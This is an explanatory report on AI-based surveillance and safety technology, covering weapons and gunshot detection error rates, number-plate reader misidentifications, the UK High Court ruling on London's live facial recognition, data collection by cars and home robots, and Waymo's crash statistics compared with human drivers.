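At a false-positive rate of 1%, about one alert in 2,000 finds a gun. Whether this is acceptable depends on the response. If a staff member opens the bag at a table by the door, the school spends perhaps half an hour a day on false alerts and finds nearly two guns a year. If each alert brings armed officers, the benefit of one correct alert has to outweigh the harm of about 2,000 armed responses to children without guns.

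The scanner in the example also misses one gun every five years. In a district with 100 such schools, that is 20 missed guns a year, and someone could use any one of them to kill several people. A school therefore cannot just raise the threshold until the false alerts stop, because the scanner would then miss more guns.

Omnilert's system was running at Antioch High School in Nashville in January 2025 when a 17-year-old fired ten shots in 17 seconds in the cafeteria, killing a 16-year-old student and then himself. The company told Undark that no camera running the software had a view of the gun (*As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist*, 2026). Critics of the school system's security said metal detectors would probably have found the gun. A student injured in the attack has sued Omnilert, alleging that it did not adequately disclose limits such as camera placement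 and lighting.

Even an immediate alert might have achieved little in those 17 seconds. At Kenwood, the first officers arrived six minutes after the principal raised the alarm. A camera can help only if the gun is visible for some time before the shooting starts, or the shooting lasts long enough for an earlier response to matter. Undark found little or no empirical evidence that these systems have prevented shootings in schools or similar places.

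Human review reduces false alerts but does not eliminate them. A middle school in Oviedo, Florida, went into lockdown after software from ZeroEyes, another detection company, flagged a student's clarinet as a gun. ZeroEyes' analysts are supposed to confirm each detection before notifying anyone. According to Jacobs, in *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet*, the district pays $250,000 for the service but would not say whether the service has ever stopped a real threat, and the company has published little about its error rates.

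### What regulators said about Evolv

Evolv sells walk-through scanners meant to detect weapons without making people stop or take off their bags. In November 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission accused the company of making false claims about how well the scanners detect weapons and ignore harmless belongings. According to a local news report quoted in Off the Kuff's *Evolv sued over false advertising claims for its AI-aided weapons detection system*, the scanners tend to flag binders, laptops, umbrellas and glasses cases, and students often have to empty their bags.

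The commission's complaint also described an October 2022 case in which a student carried a seven-inch knife past an Evolv scanner and stabbed another student. Officials then raised the scanner's sensitivity, and the false-alarm rate reached 50%, according to the complaint. Evolv had advertised both good detection and few false alarms, but a buyer needs to know whether a scanner achieves both at the same setting.

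Evolv settled, so no court tested the allegations at a trial. It agreed to stop making unsupported claims and to let some schools cancel their contracts. The school district in Mansfield, Texas, said it was pleased with the scanners and would keep them. A district's satisfaction is poor evidence that the scanners are accurate, because a missed weapon may go unnoticed.

### Was it a gunshot?

Gunshot detection relies on microphones, usually on rooftops and lampposts. When several of them pick up a bang, software uses the differences in arrival time to locate it. If the bang came from point $x$ and reached microphones at $s_1$ and $s_2$ at times $t_1$ and $t_2$, then

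$$\lVert x-s_1\rVert-\lVert x-s_2\rVert=c\,(t_1-t_2)$$

where $c$ is the speed of sound, about 343 metres per second. This places the source somewhere on a curve, and a third microphone gives a second curve that crosses the first. It is harder to tell what made the noise, since fireworks and backfiring engines can sound like guns. At SoundThinking, whose ShotSpotter is the best-known system, software classifies the sound and an employee listens to the recording before the company alerts the police.

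New York City's comptroller audited ShotSpotter in 2024. Police responded to 940 alerts in June 2023 and confirmed 122 of them (13%) as shootings. They judged 47 (5%) to be unfounded and could not confirm the other 771 (82%). In the months the auditors sampled, the confirmed share ranged from 8% to 20%. Chicago's inspector general found in 2021 that police had recorded evidence of a gun crime after 9% of about 50,000 alerts over 17 months.

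SoundThinking replies that an unconfirmed alert is not necessarily a false one. Officers may find no casings because revolvers don't eject them or because someone has picked them up, and witnesses may not want to talk. This is a fair objection to reading the New York figures as an 87% error rate. But the company's claim of 97% accuracy relies on police reporting mistakes, and officers who find an empty street usually cannot tell whether the alert was wrong. The audit's counts for June 2023 are consistent with anywhere from 13% to 95% of alerts being real gunfire.

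The uncertainty matters to people near the microphones because officers arrive expecting an armed person. In January 2024 a Chicago officer responding to a ShotSpotter alert fired at a boy and missed. The city's police oversight office said the boy had probably been lighting fireworks. Correct alerts can also lead to police shootings. In 2021 a Chicago officer responding to real gunfire chased 13-year-old Adam Toledo and shot him dead less than a second after the boy dropped a gun. Chicago's inspector general found that some officers treated frequent alerts in a neighbourhood as part of their grounds for stopping people there, so even unconfirmed alerts could help justify a stop.

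The case for accepting these risks is that gunshot detectors help police reach wounded people sooner, including when nobody calls for help. In *Use of ShotSpotter detection technology decreases prehospital time for patients sustaining gunshot wounds*, Goldenberg and colleagues (2019) found that patients in Camden, New Jersey, got to hospital faster when ShotSpotter had detected the shooting, but found no significant difference in deaths. So few patients die after reaching a trauma centre that a study in one city could miss a modest benefit.

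*Impact of ShotSpotter Technology on Firearm Homicides and Arrests Among Large Metropolitan Counties* (Doucette and colleagues, 2021) compared 68 counties between 1999 and 2016 and found no significant effect on gun homicides. ShotSpotter may cover only a few neighbourhoods in a county, so this result does not rule out local benefits. The economists Michael Topper and Toshio Ferrazares found that police in Chicago took longer to reach the scene of urgent emergency calls after the city introduced ShotSpotter, and attributed the delay to the time officers spent on alerts.

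### Stolen cars that were not stolen

A number-plate reader photographs passing vehicles, converts each plate into text and looks it up in a "hot list" of stolen or wanted vehicles. It can misread a character, or read the plate correctly but match it to an entry that is out of date or belongs to another vehicle.

Most misread plates are harmless because the wrong number is not on the hot list. Suppose a plate reader scans 20,000 cars a day and misreads 2% of the plates, or 400. If one in 2,000 possible numbers is on the hot list and the misreads fall at random, a misread will match a listed vehicle about every five days. Few drivers are affected, but those who are may face a police stop designed for armed car thieves.

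Denise Green, a 47-year-old Black bus driver, was driving home in a burgundy Lexus in San Francisco one night in 2009 when a patrol car's number plate reader mistook a 3 on her plate for a 7. The misread number belonged to a stolen grey GMC truck. The officers in the patrol car could not make out her plate in the dark and the reader's photograph was blurred, but they radioed the match to colleagues. Another officer pulled up behind Green and did not compare her plate with the number he had heard.

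Several officers pointed guns at Green, ordered her to her knees and handcuffed her. They found the mistake when they finally checked her actual plate. A lower court ruled for the city, but a federal appeals court overturned that decision in 2014 and held that a jury could find the stop unreasonable. San Francisco later paid her $495,000.

An outdated list of stolen cars can cause the same kind of stop even when the camera reads the plate correctly. In 2018, deputies in Contra Costa County, California, held Brian Hofer and his brother at gunpoint because their rental car was still listed as stolen after police had recovered it. To prevent such stops, police have to remove recovered cars from the list promptly, and every force with a copy of the list has to update it.

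In August 2020, police in Aurora, Colorado, stopped Brittney Gilliam, who had taken her young relatives out to a nail salon. Officers drew their guns, made four Black girls aged 6 to 17 lie face down in a car park, and handcuffed two of them. Gilliam's plate number matched that of a stolen vehicle, but the stolen vehicle was a motorcycle registered in Montana, and she was driving a car with Colorado plates. Officers could have discovered the error before drawing their guns by checking the state and vehicle type against the entry on the list. Aurora agreed in 2024 to pay $1.9 million.

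## What do people lose who are recorded but suspected of nothing?

Most people recorded by cameras never trigger a match, but they can still lose privacy. A system may identify them without their agreement, or link sightings of them into a record of their movements. An organisation may use their data in ways they never expected. People who know about the cameras may also change what they do, for example by staying away from a protest.

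### Four kinds of loss

Strangers in a crowd can see a person's face but usually don't know their name. Facial recognition removes that anonymity for anyone whose photograph is on the watchlist, which can include people who aren't suspects. London's police may also search for missing people, vulnerable people and, in some cases, victims of serious crime, according to Holgate and Farbey's (2026) judgment in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*. Passers-by who aren't on the list stay nameless, but the software has to measure their faces to check. The Home Office's *Operation Centron DPIA*, a privacy assessment for immigration officers' camera vans, confirms that the vans extract a face template from everyone who walks through the cameras' zone.

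Tracking depends on storage, because one record of a car on a high street reveals little, but a year of records can reveal where the driver lives, works and worships. British police may keep number-plate records for up to a year, so a commuter who passes the same camera twice a day on 230 working days leaves 460 of them. Removing names doesn't solve the problem. In *Unique in the Crowd* (2013), de Montjoye and colleagues studied the phone locations of 1.5 million people and found that knowing where someone was at four different times was enough to single out 95% of them. Anyone who knows that much about a person could then find the rest of that person's record.

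Data that people gave for one purpose can be reused for another. British passport holders supply a photograph so that they can travel, but Liberty Investigates' *Police secretly conducting facial recognition searches of passport database* found that police had been running face searches on the photographs of all 46 million of them since at least 2019. According to Privacy International's *Revealed*, these searches rose from two in 2020 to 417 in 2023.

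Some people stay away from public events to avoid being recorded. This loss is the hardest to measure because nobody counts the people who stay at home. Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, told the High Court that she had skipped a demonstration at the King's Coronation after police announced that they would use live facial recognition there. She also avoids the Notting Hill Carnival. One campaigner's account cannot show how common this is. Jonathon Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) offers broader evidence of changed behaviour: views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell after the 2013 revelations about online surveillance by the US government. But reading an article in private is different from marching in public, so the size of that fall is a poor guide to how much cameras deter people from protesting.

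### What London's police delete and what they keep

When a passer-by doesn't match anyone on the watchlist, the Metropolitan Police's software immediately deletes the template of their face and blurs the face on the operator's screen. The force deletes the watchlist within 24 hours but, with some exceptions, keeps the video for up to 31 days. If the video shows faces clearly, officers could make new templates from it during that time.

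The police and their critics disagree about how far deletion addresses concerns about scanning. The Metropolitan Police emphasises the more than 2,100 arrests since the start of 2024, with over 1,400 people charged or cautioned. Big Brother Watch emphasises the 4.2 million faces scanned in 2025 and calls the cameras "identity checkpoints". The published totals for faces scanned look inconsistent mainly because they cover different periods. A statistician at the Equality and Human Rights Commission, Britain's equality regulator, counted the faces in 130 deployments for the High Court case. *Live facial recognition cameras may become ‘commonplace’ as police use soars* drew on police documents for a national total.

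| Period | Area | Faces scanned | Who gives the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 Sept 2024 to 10 May 2025 | London | 1,707,194 | Equality and Human Rights Commission |
| Sept 2024 to Sept 2025 | London | over 3 million | Police annual report |
| "Last year", probably 1 Jan to 10 Oct 2025 | London | over 3 million | Police statement on the court ruling |
| Calendar year 2025 | London | 4.2 million | Big Brother Watch |
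| An earlier year | England and Wales | nearly 5 million | Wilding and Boffey |

The dates in the third row are an inference. The police statement gives 12 false alerts for "last year", and the judgment gives the same number for 1 January to 10 October 2025. If police scanned 4.2 million faces at an even pace over 2025, they would have reached about 3.3 million by 10 October, which is consistent with the inference. The totals count faces rather than people, so a commuter who walks past a camera on ten mornings is counted ten times.

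In the year to September 2025, police made fewer than one arrest for every 3,000 faces scanned. Whether those arrests justify the scanning depends partly on whether tiny losses of privacy add up across many people. When the campaigner Ed Bridges challenged South Wales Police, the Court of Appeal held in 2020 that the effect on a passer-by whom officers did not stop was negligible. It added that the effect did not carry more weight because many other people experienced it too.

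That reasoning works well for tracking but less well for protest. If police really delete each template, the thousandth scan of a person reveals no more than the first. But if scanning keeps people away from a protest, everyone who wanted a large demonstration loses something, and the loss grows with each person who stays away. The Metropolitan Police's own policy also requires officers to treat a deployment as harder to justify when it affects more people.

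### The High Court ruling of April 2026

Carlo filed her claim in May 2024 with Shaun Thompson, whom the cameras had misidentified as his brother. The police then reviewed their policy, conceded that parts of it were unclear and could seem too permissive, and published a new one that September. Thompson and Carlo withdrew their challenge to the old policy under a settlement that included a payment to Thompson, and challenged the new policy instead. The court therefore never ruled on whether the police had stopped him lawfully.

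Thompson and Carlo argued that the new policy left officers so much choice about where to put cameras that it lacked the quality of law. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, the state may interfere with privacy, expression or assembly only under rules that are public, clear enough for people to foresee their effects, and tight enough to prevent arbitrary decisions. Thompson and Carlo accepted that police have the power to use live facial recognition, and they did not argue that its use was disproportionate.

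South Wales Police had failed that test in the Bridges case. Its documents allowed officers to put "other persons where intelligence is required" on a watchlist, which could mean almost anyone, and set no criteria for choosing a location. The Metropolitan Police's new policy allows three kinds of deployment: at hotspots for crime or missing people, at events or important infrastructure that need protection, and at places where specific intelligence suggests a wanted or missing person will be. It also limits who may be on each watchlist. Before every deployment, a senior officer has to decide whether a less intrusive method would work and whether the benefit justifies the effect on the public.

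Most of the argument concerned crime hotspots. The police divide London into hexagons 400 metres across and can treat one as a hotspot if its crime rate, or the rise in that rate, is in the top quarter for the local area. Because either measure is enough, up to half of the hexagons could qualify. Martin Utley, a professor of operational research who gave evidence for the claimants, estimated that hotspots and the routes into them covered 85% of London, or 62% counting only roads and paths. The police said that hotspots covered 25% of London, and that the parts of them where a camera could stand covered 7.6%.

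Holgate and Farbey found none of these percentages helpful, because the area a rule covers does not show how clear the rule is. The judges concluded that the policy prevented arbitrary choices because the police had to satisfy the rules on watchlists, place, purpose and proportionality together. They dismissed the claim on 21 April 2026.

That is a sound answer to a question about arbitrary power, but it does little to address an objection to the number of cameras. The judges also wrote that once a watchlist can locate some people, adding other names makes "no more or less intrusion" on innocent passers-by. This is doubtful, because test results in the same judgment put the false-alert rate at about one in 60,000 faces with 1,000 people on the list and one in 6,000 with 10,000, so extra names do affect innocent people. The average London watchlist in the commission's sample had 15,537 entries.

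The judges said very little about race. The claimants' barrister suggested that the policy could lead to more cameras in areas where ethnic minorities live, but the judges said he had "no more than faintly asserted" the point. Nobody challenged the police's account of the National Physical Laboratory's tests, and the claimants did not rely on public bodies' legal duty to consider equality. Bridges had relied on that duty, and Ball (2026), in *Britain's Facial Recognition Boom Runs on Police Policy, Not Statute*, lists South Wales Police's weak safeguards against racial and gender bias among the grounds on which Bridges won. In the High Court's *Press Summary* (2026), the judges accept that a policy authorising discrimination could be unlawful. A challenge on that ground with better evidence could therefore still succeed.

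Page (2026) also argues in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* that the narrow claim left significant questions unanswered. According to Big Brother Watch's *Responding to live facial recognition judgment*, Thompson said he had decided to appeal, and the group began raising money for the appeal. Malcolm Dowden, a privacy lawyer quoted in Computer Weekly's *UK High Court dismisses facial-recognition judicial review case*, expected the ruling to encourage wider use of facial recognition, including in immigration control.

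### From deportation orders to overstayed visas

Within seven months, the Home Office was planning such use. The February 2026 version of its *IE Facial Recognition Policy* confined deployments to specified ports. Its immigration officers ran three facial recognition trials at the Welsh port of Holyhead between November 2025 and February 2026. The trials targeted people arriving from Ireland who were subject to deportation orders or to warrants for immigration crimes, according to Eastern Eye's *UK immigration crackdown*. The cameras recorded 10,264 faces and produced two correct alerts, according to IBTimes UK's *UK Home Office Plans Facial Recognition Rollout To Target Unlawful Re-Entry* (2026).

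Documents published in October 2026, which the Guardian reported on 4 November, describe "general immigration enforcement" at transport hubs and public events. Watchlists could include people who have overstayed a visa, which can be a civil matter rather than a crime. The Home Office said it was considering further trials. It argues that cameras would help officers find people without repeatedly visiting homes and workplaces and disturbing others there. Its policy excludes children from watchlists. According to The Dispute Index's *Home Office defends immigration facial recognition; groups object* (2026), the policy also forbids enforcement based on an automated alert alone.

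Deleting the templates of passers-by would not prevent this kind of reuse, because officials can change the watchlist without changing the camera, the software or the deletion rule. People who accepted the cameras as a way to catch violent offenders would then be walking through an immigration check. A list that included overstayers could also be much longer than the ones at Holyhead, which had at most 6,535 entries, and would produce more false alerts. The3million, a group that represents EU citizens in Britain, fears that errors in the Home Office's digital visa records would put people on the list who have a right to be in the country.

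The policy names the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner as one of its external overseers. The commissioner, William Webster, told Liberty Investigates that the Home Office had not consulted him and that immigration use was outside his remit, according to Biometric Update's *UK plan to use LFR for immigration control tests limit of proportionality*.

Police in the United States have already used number-plate data in ways further from its original purpose. Flock Safety sells plate readers to towns mainly to find stolen cars and solve local crimes, and lets police forces search one another's cameras. In May 2025 the sheriff's office in Johnson County, Texas, searched more than 83,000 cameras across the country for a woman's car. The reason entered in the search log, which the news site 404 Media obtained, was "had an abortion, search for female".

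The sheriff said her family feared for her health and that deputies only wanted to find her. Records that emerged later showed the deputies had opened a "death investigation" into the fetus and asked prosecutors whether they could charge her. Prosecutors said they could not. Some of the cameras were in states where abortion is legal, and the drivers and town councils there had no say in the search.

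### Cars that film the street

A driverless taxi films the people around it because it needs to avoid them. Unlike a police camera van, it has no sign warning pedestrians that they are being recorded. Waymo's taxis also have cameras inside, which the company says it uses to check on passengers, find lost property and keep the cars clean. Waymo says the cabin microphones are on only while a passenger is talking to its support staff.

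Police use these recordings in investigations. In a training document that Vice published in 2022, San Francisco police told officers that driverless cars were "recording their surroundings continuously" and could help investigations. Bloomberg reported in 2023 that detectives investigating the killing of an Uber driver had used a warrant to seek footage from Waymo. In April 2025, Los Angeles police published video from a Waymo taxi to help find a hit-and-run driver.

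Police can request footage from Waymo because the company chose to keep it. Waymo says it hands over footage only in response to a valid legal request, usually a warrant, subpoena or court order, and that it resists requests that are too broad. A warrant makes officers justify their interest in a particular place and time, but it doesn't protect the other people in the footage. Officers can run a retrospective facial recognition search on any clear face.

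Privately owned cars also collect data. In January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission accused General Motors and its subsidiary OnStar of selling data on drivers' locations and habits without proper consent. According to the complaint, the companies collected some drivers' locations as often as every three seconds. Drivers had signed up for a feature that was supposed to help them drive better, but General Motors passed records of their hard braking, speeding and late-night driving to credit-reporting firms, and insurers used the firms' reports to set prices or refuse cover. The final order, issued in January 2026, bars General Motors from giving such data to those firms for five years and requires the company to get drivers' consent before collecting most of it.

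Staff who handle recordings can also leak them. Reuters reported in 2023 that Tesla employees had shared customers' videos in internal chats between 2019 and 2022, including one of a naked man approaching a car. Tesla had told customers that camera recordings would remain anonymous, but former employees said their software could show where a video was recorded.

### Robots in the home

A robot vacuum cleaner with a camera films from floor level in rooms where police would need a warrant to put a camera. In 2022 MIT Technology Review obtained 15 images that test versions of iRobot's Roomba had taken in people's homes, including one of a woman on a toilet. iRobot had sent such pictures to Scale AI, whose contractors label images used to train software to recognise objects, and workers in Venezuela had posted some of them in online groups.

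iRobot replied that these were development models with a label warning of video recording, and that the people using them had agreed to share data. Several testers later told the magazine that they had not understood that human beings would look at the pictures. Their consent covered the recording, but few people would think to ask who labels the images, in which country and under what supervision.

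A more capable robot may routinely let a stranger see inside the home. In October 2025, 1X began taking orders for NEO, a humanoid home robot. For chores that NEO can't yet do alone, 1X relies on remote operators who wear a headset and see through the robot's cameras. 1X says the owner has to approve a session, can mark rooms as off limits and can have people blurred. These controls help the owner, but a guest or a cleaner may not know that anyone is watching.

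### What technical measures prevent

Processing data on the device means that a robot or camera analyses the picture itself and sends out only the result, such as a floor plan or an alert. This would have kept the Roomba pictures away from contractors, provided the robot never uploaded any for training. Developers have a reason to upload some anyway, because they most want to study the pictures that confuse the system. The manufacturer can also use a software update to change what the device sends out. A camera that does all its matching on the device can still identify a person in the street.

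Deleting records sooner limits how many sightings anyone can link. If police kept number-plate records for a day instead of a year, the commuter with 460 records would have two. But officers could not look back when someone reports a crime a week later, which is why police resist very short limits. A short limit also doesn't prevent an immediate match or delete a copy that someone made before the deadline. The public has to trust that deletion happens, unless an outside auditor can inspect the system's logs.

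Blurring hides faces from people who watch a screen or label pictures, but not from facial recognition software that reads the image before it is blurred, as London's does. Clothes, tattoos, a number plate or a front door can still identify someone, and the blurring software will miss some faces. Even a blurred face may be recognisable to a machine. In *Defeating Image Obfuscation with Deep Learning* (2016), McPherson, Shokri and Shmatikov trained neural networks that could often pick the right person from a known group after pixelation or YouTube's blurring tool had made the face unrecognisable to people. Covering the face with a solid block removes more information, but it also hides where a pedestrian is looking, which developers of driverless cars may want to use to predict whether that person will step into the road.

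People on the street cannot see any of these measures. Someone deciding whether to join a march sees a police van with cameras on its roof, but cannot tell whether its software will delete a facial template in a second or keep it for a year. The Equality and Human Rights Commission told the High Court that police should need a stronger justification for using live facial recognition at protests than elsewhere. If police left the cameras off at a march and announced this in advance, they would reassure people in a way that deletion settings cannot.

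## Are driverless cars safer than human drivers?

On city streets in the United States, Waymo's driverless taxis are involved in far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. Both the company's own figures and an outside study show this. There is much less evidence on deaths, and other American operators don't publish the mileage needed to make the same comparison.

### Crashes per million miles

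If a fleet has $c$ crashes in $m$ million miles, and human drivers in similar conditions have $r$ crashes per million miles, the reduction is

$$1-\frac{c/m}{r}$$

Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Its rates imply about 183 crashes in which someone reported an injury, or 0.67 per million miles. That is 82% lower than the company's benchmark for human drivers, which is 3.77 per million miles.

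Most of the difficulty is in choosing $r$, the human crash rate used for comparison. Waymo's benchmark is 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix, 2.49 in Los Angeles and 6.71 in San Francisco. A fleet with a rate of 2.5 would be 28% above the human rate in Phoenix, about equal to it in Los Angeles and 63% below it in San Francisco.

The comparison also depends on whether crashes or crashed vehicles are counted. American police recorded 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A driverless car company counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so 3.3 is the right benchmark. If 1.9 were used instead, a fleet as safe as human drivers would look more than 70% worse.

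Minor crashes are also hard to compare, because people and companies report them differently. American drivers generally have to tell the police about a crash only if someone is hurt or the damage exceeds a set sum, often $1,000. Even then, many don't report it, for instance to avoid higher insurance premiums. Around half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes go unreported, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers.

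Driverless car companies have to report crashes to NHTSA, the federal regulator, and until June 2025 they had to include trivial contacts, such as scraping the underside of the car when entering a car park. In 41% of the collisions Waymo reported, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* describes a September 2026 report in which a Tesla robotaxi drove over a pothole in Dallas at about 29 mph. This counted as an injury crash because a passenger said they had sought medical care, though few human drivers would call the police about hitting a pothole.

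To correct for this, Waymo raises the human crash count, using a federal estimate that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police. IIHS instead removes minor crashes from the driverless count. The table shows how the result for injury crashes changes with the benchmark. The second and third rows are calculated from the two sets of figures.

| Human benchmark | Human rate per million miles | Waymo rate | Reduction |
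|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's, corrected for unreported crashes | 3.77 | 0.67 | 82% |
| Waymo's, without the correction | 2.56 | 0.67 | 74% |
| IIHS's, with all of Waymo's injury crashes | 1.49 | 0.67 | 55% |
| IIHS's, with only the Waymo crashes a person would report | 1.49 | 0.28 | 81% |

The comparison in the third row is unfair to Waymo because Waymo's figure includes every passenger's complaint of pain, while the human figure includes only injuries in police reports. The two figures also cover different years and different shares of driving in each city. Waymo's rate is still less than half the human rate.

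### What Waymo's data contain

Waymo takes its own crash data from its reports to the regulator and the crash rates for human drivers from state police records. It leaves out motorways and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its taxis drive most. It counts crashes regardless of who was at fault. The table shows how many injury crashes of each type human drivers would be expected to have over the distance Waymo's taxis drove.

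| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at a junction | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| One vehicle running into another from behind | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Based on about 183 injury crashes, the 95% confidence interval for the overall reduction is roughly 79% to 85%. Waymo counted three crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, compared with about 58 predicted by the benchmark. That is a 95% reduction, with an interval of about 85% to 99%. These intervals, calculated from the counts, account for chance but not for errors in the benchmark. For example, the 32% correction is a national estimate that may not fit these cities.

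A few missing records could also change a result based on a count of three. Waymo counts a crash as serious only if a police report confirms the injury, and marks the case "unknown" if it can't get the report in time. Three more confirmed cases would lower the reduction from 95% to 90%.

In December 2025, a Waymo spokesperson told CBS News that the company had achieved "a fivefold reduction in injury-related crashes" (80%) and twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians (a reduction of about 92%) (*U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, 2025). These figures probably come from data Waymo released in September 2025. The June 2026 figures are 5.6-fold and 13-fold, so the spokesperson, if anything, slightly understated the reductions. But the spokesperson was answering a question about Waymo's taxis passing stopped school buses,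 and an average over all crashes is weak evidence about one particular fault.

The method comes from peer-reviewed papers led by Waymo's researchers in *Traffic Injury Prevention*. Kusano and colleagues (2024) analyzed 7.1 million miles and found 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer police-reported crashes than with human drivers. Their 2025 paper covered 56.7 million miles and separated eleven types of crash. Based on that paper, Waymo reports 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. Peer reviewers could check the reasoning, but the driverless mileage data still came from Waymo.

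### Insurance claims

Waymo also worked with the reinsurer Swiss Re on two studies of liability claims, which other people make against a vehicle's insurance for damage or injury. These claims cover some crashes that are never reported to the police, so they avoid part of the reporting problem. Both studies compared Waymo's cars with privately driven cars insured in the same postcodes.

The first study covered 3.8 million miles and found 76% fewer property damage claims and no injury claims. The second covered 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that this second study found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than the overall driving population.

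Critics cited by Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that comparing new, sensor-laden taxis with a human fleet that includes old cars mostly shows that automatic emergency braking works. The second insurance study also used a stricter benchmark, human drivers in cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Waymo still had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims. The injury figures from the study's two benchmarks imply that human drivers in newer cars had about a fifth fewer injury claims than average. Newer cars therefore explain only a small part of Waymo's advantage, at least over these 25 million miles.

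### An outside count

With funding from IIHS, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) built a separate comparison in *Rise of the machines*. They started with 1,692 reports to the regulator from 2021 to 2024 and removed duplicates, which left 977 incidents. They then excluded incidents that happened off public roads, with the automation switched off, or without a real crash. They read the descriptions of the remaining 736 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one if the car had no expensive sensors. They answered yes or maybe for 22%.

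Waymo's cars had 64 of these crashes over about 50 million miles of driving without a human. Their rate was 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas, a reduction of 68% (95% interval 60% to 75%). The rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, based on 14 Waymo crashes. The severity of another seven was unknown in the reports. If all seven had injured someone, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 72%.

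The overall reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that inconsistent police reporting may explain the gap. The injury figures support this, because people report injuries more reliably than dents, and the reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco was 76%. In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was 3% higher than human drivers', but this was based on two crashes in about half a million miles, which is compatible with anything from an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times it.

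The study isn't wholly independent of Waymo. The company supplied the mileage and wrote the crash descriptions, and two of the three researchers had earlier helped Waymo staff draw up a checklist for such comparisons. The descriptions may bias the results. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to read crash reports from every American operator. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact indicated that the automated car was the striking vehicle, but the model, working from the operator's text, identified it as such in only seven. Human readers may be more accurate than the model, but they read the same operator-written descriptions.

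### Objections to the comparison

Average human driving is the right benchmark for predicting what happens if a robotaxi replaces a typical trip, but it includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Streetsblog USA calls the human bar "way too low". Teoh and colleagues accept that beating the average doesn't make a car "safe", and regard comparison with a careful driver as a legitimate but separate question. Waymo compares its software with an attentive, sober driver in simulation, but nobody knows how many miles such people drive, so their actual crash rate can't be calculated.

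Robotaxis may also drive on easier roads and in better weather. Both Waymo and IIHS exclude motorways from the human figures. Nearly half of the Waymo crashes in the IIHS sample still happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human crashes, and slower crashes hurt fewer people. Waymo's weighting by neighbourhood corrects for some of this, while IIHS's benchmark covers whole urban areas. None of Waymo's cities gets much snow, and Waymo can stop driving when conditions are bad. The Dallas Observer's *Waymo suspends robotaxi operation in Dallas following scrutiny over software, safety* describes a suspension in six cities over the risk of driving into floodwater, while human drivers there stayed on the road.

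Neither study adjusts for time of day. In the IIHS sample, 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, against 27% of human drivers' crashes. Either Waymo does more of its driving at night, when human crash rates are higher, in which case the comparison understates its advantage, or its cars do relatively worse in the dark. Jang summarises a 2024 study by Abdel-Aty and Ding that matched 2,100 crashes of automated cars with 35,113 crashes of human-driven cars and found that the automated cars were at greater risk at dawn and dusk. Their sample included cars with driver assistance, so the finding may not apply to driverless taxis.

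A driverless car could also cause crashes without being hit, for example by braking so hard that the car behind swerves into someone else. Waymo leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, and police records also omit vehicles that nobody hit, so the comparison is consistent but misses this kind of harm. The evidence is better on cars that hit a Waymo from behind. Rear-end crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, and in most of those that IIHS examined, another driver ran into the taxi. If abrupt braking were a serious problem, other drivers should hit Waymo's cars from behind more often than they hit human-driven ones. Teoh and colleagues found a rate 40% lower, although the interval runs from 65% lower to 3% higher.

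A stronger objection is that driverless cars are often empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger, whereas a human-driven car always has at least one person in it. Jang estimates that empty cars explain about 42% of the difference in how often driverless and human crashes injure someone. Waymo replies that its airbags fire whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes in which any vehicle's airbag went off are also down by 82%. This is a good reply because it shows that Waymo's cars have fewer violent crashes, which empty seats can't explain.

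Miles driven without a passenger still matter when comparing trips. If half of Waymo's miles everywhere were empty, it would have about 1.35 injury crashes for every million miles driven with a passenger, which is 64% below the human benchmark instead of 82%.

Waymo also pools miles driven by many versions of its software, so years of good results could hide a bad update. Comparing successive editions of the data provides a rough check. Waymo reported an 82% reduction in injury crashes at both 170 million and 271 million miles, so the newest 100 million miles must have been about as safe as the earlier ones. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* gives a cumulative rate of 0.58 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix up to December 2025. Six months later the rate was 0.56, which implies about 0.5 over the miles in between. A fault that lasted two weeks would still not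 show up in half-yearly totals.

Phil Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, has argued that dashboards showing totals can serve as public relations, playing down rare failures and minor incidents, according to Infobae. Waymo does publish which crashes it counts, so outsiders can challenge how it classifies them, but they can't check a company's mileage in the same way.

### Deaths

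Human drivers in the IIHS comparison were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or about one every 45 million miles. Waymo had none in 50 million miles to 2024. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have about a one in three chance of having no fatal crashes over that distance, so Waymo's record is very weak evidence that its cars have fewer fatal crashes than human drivers.

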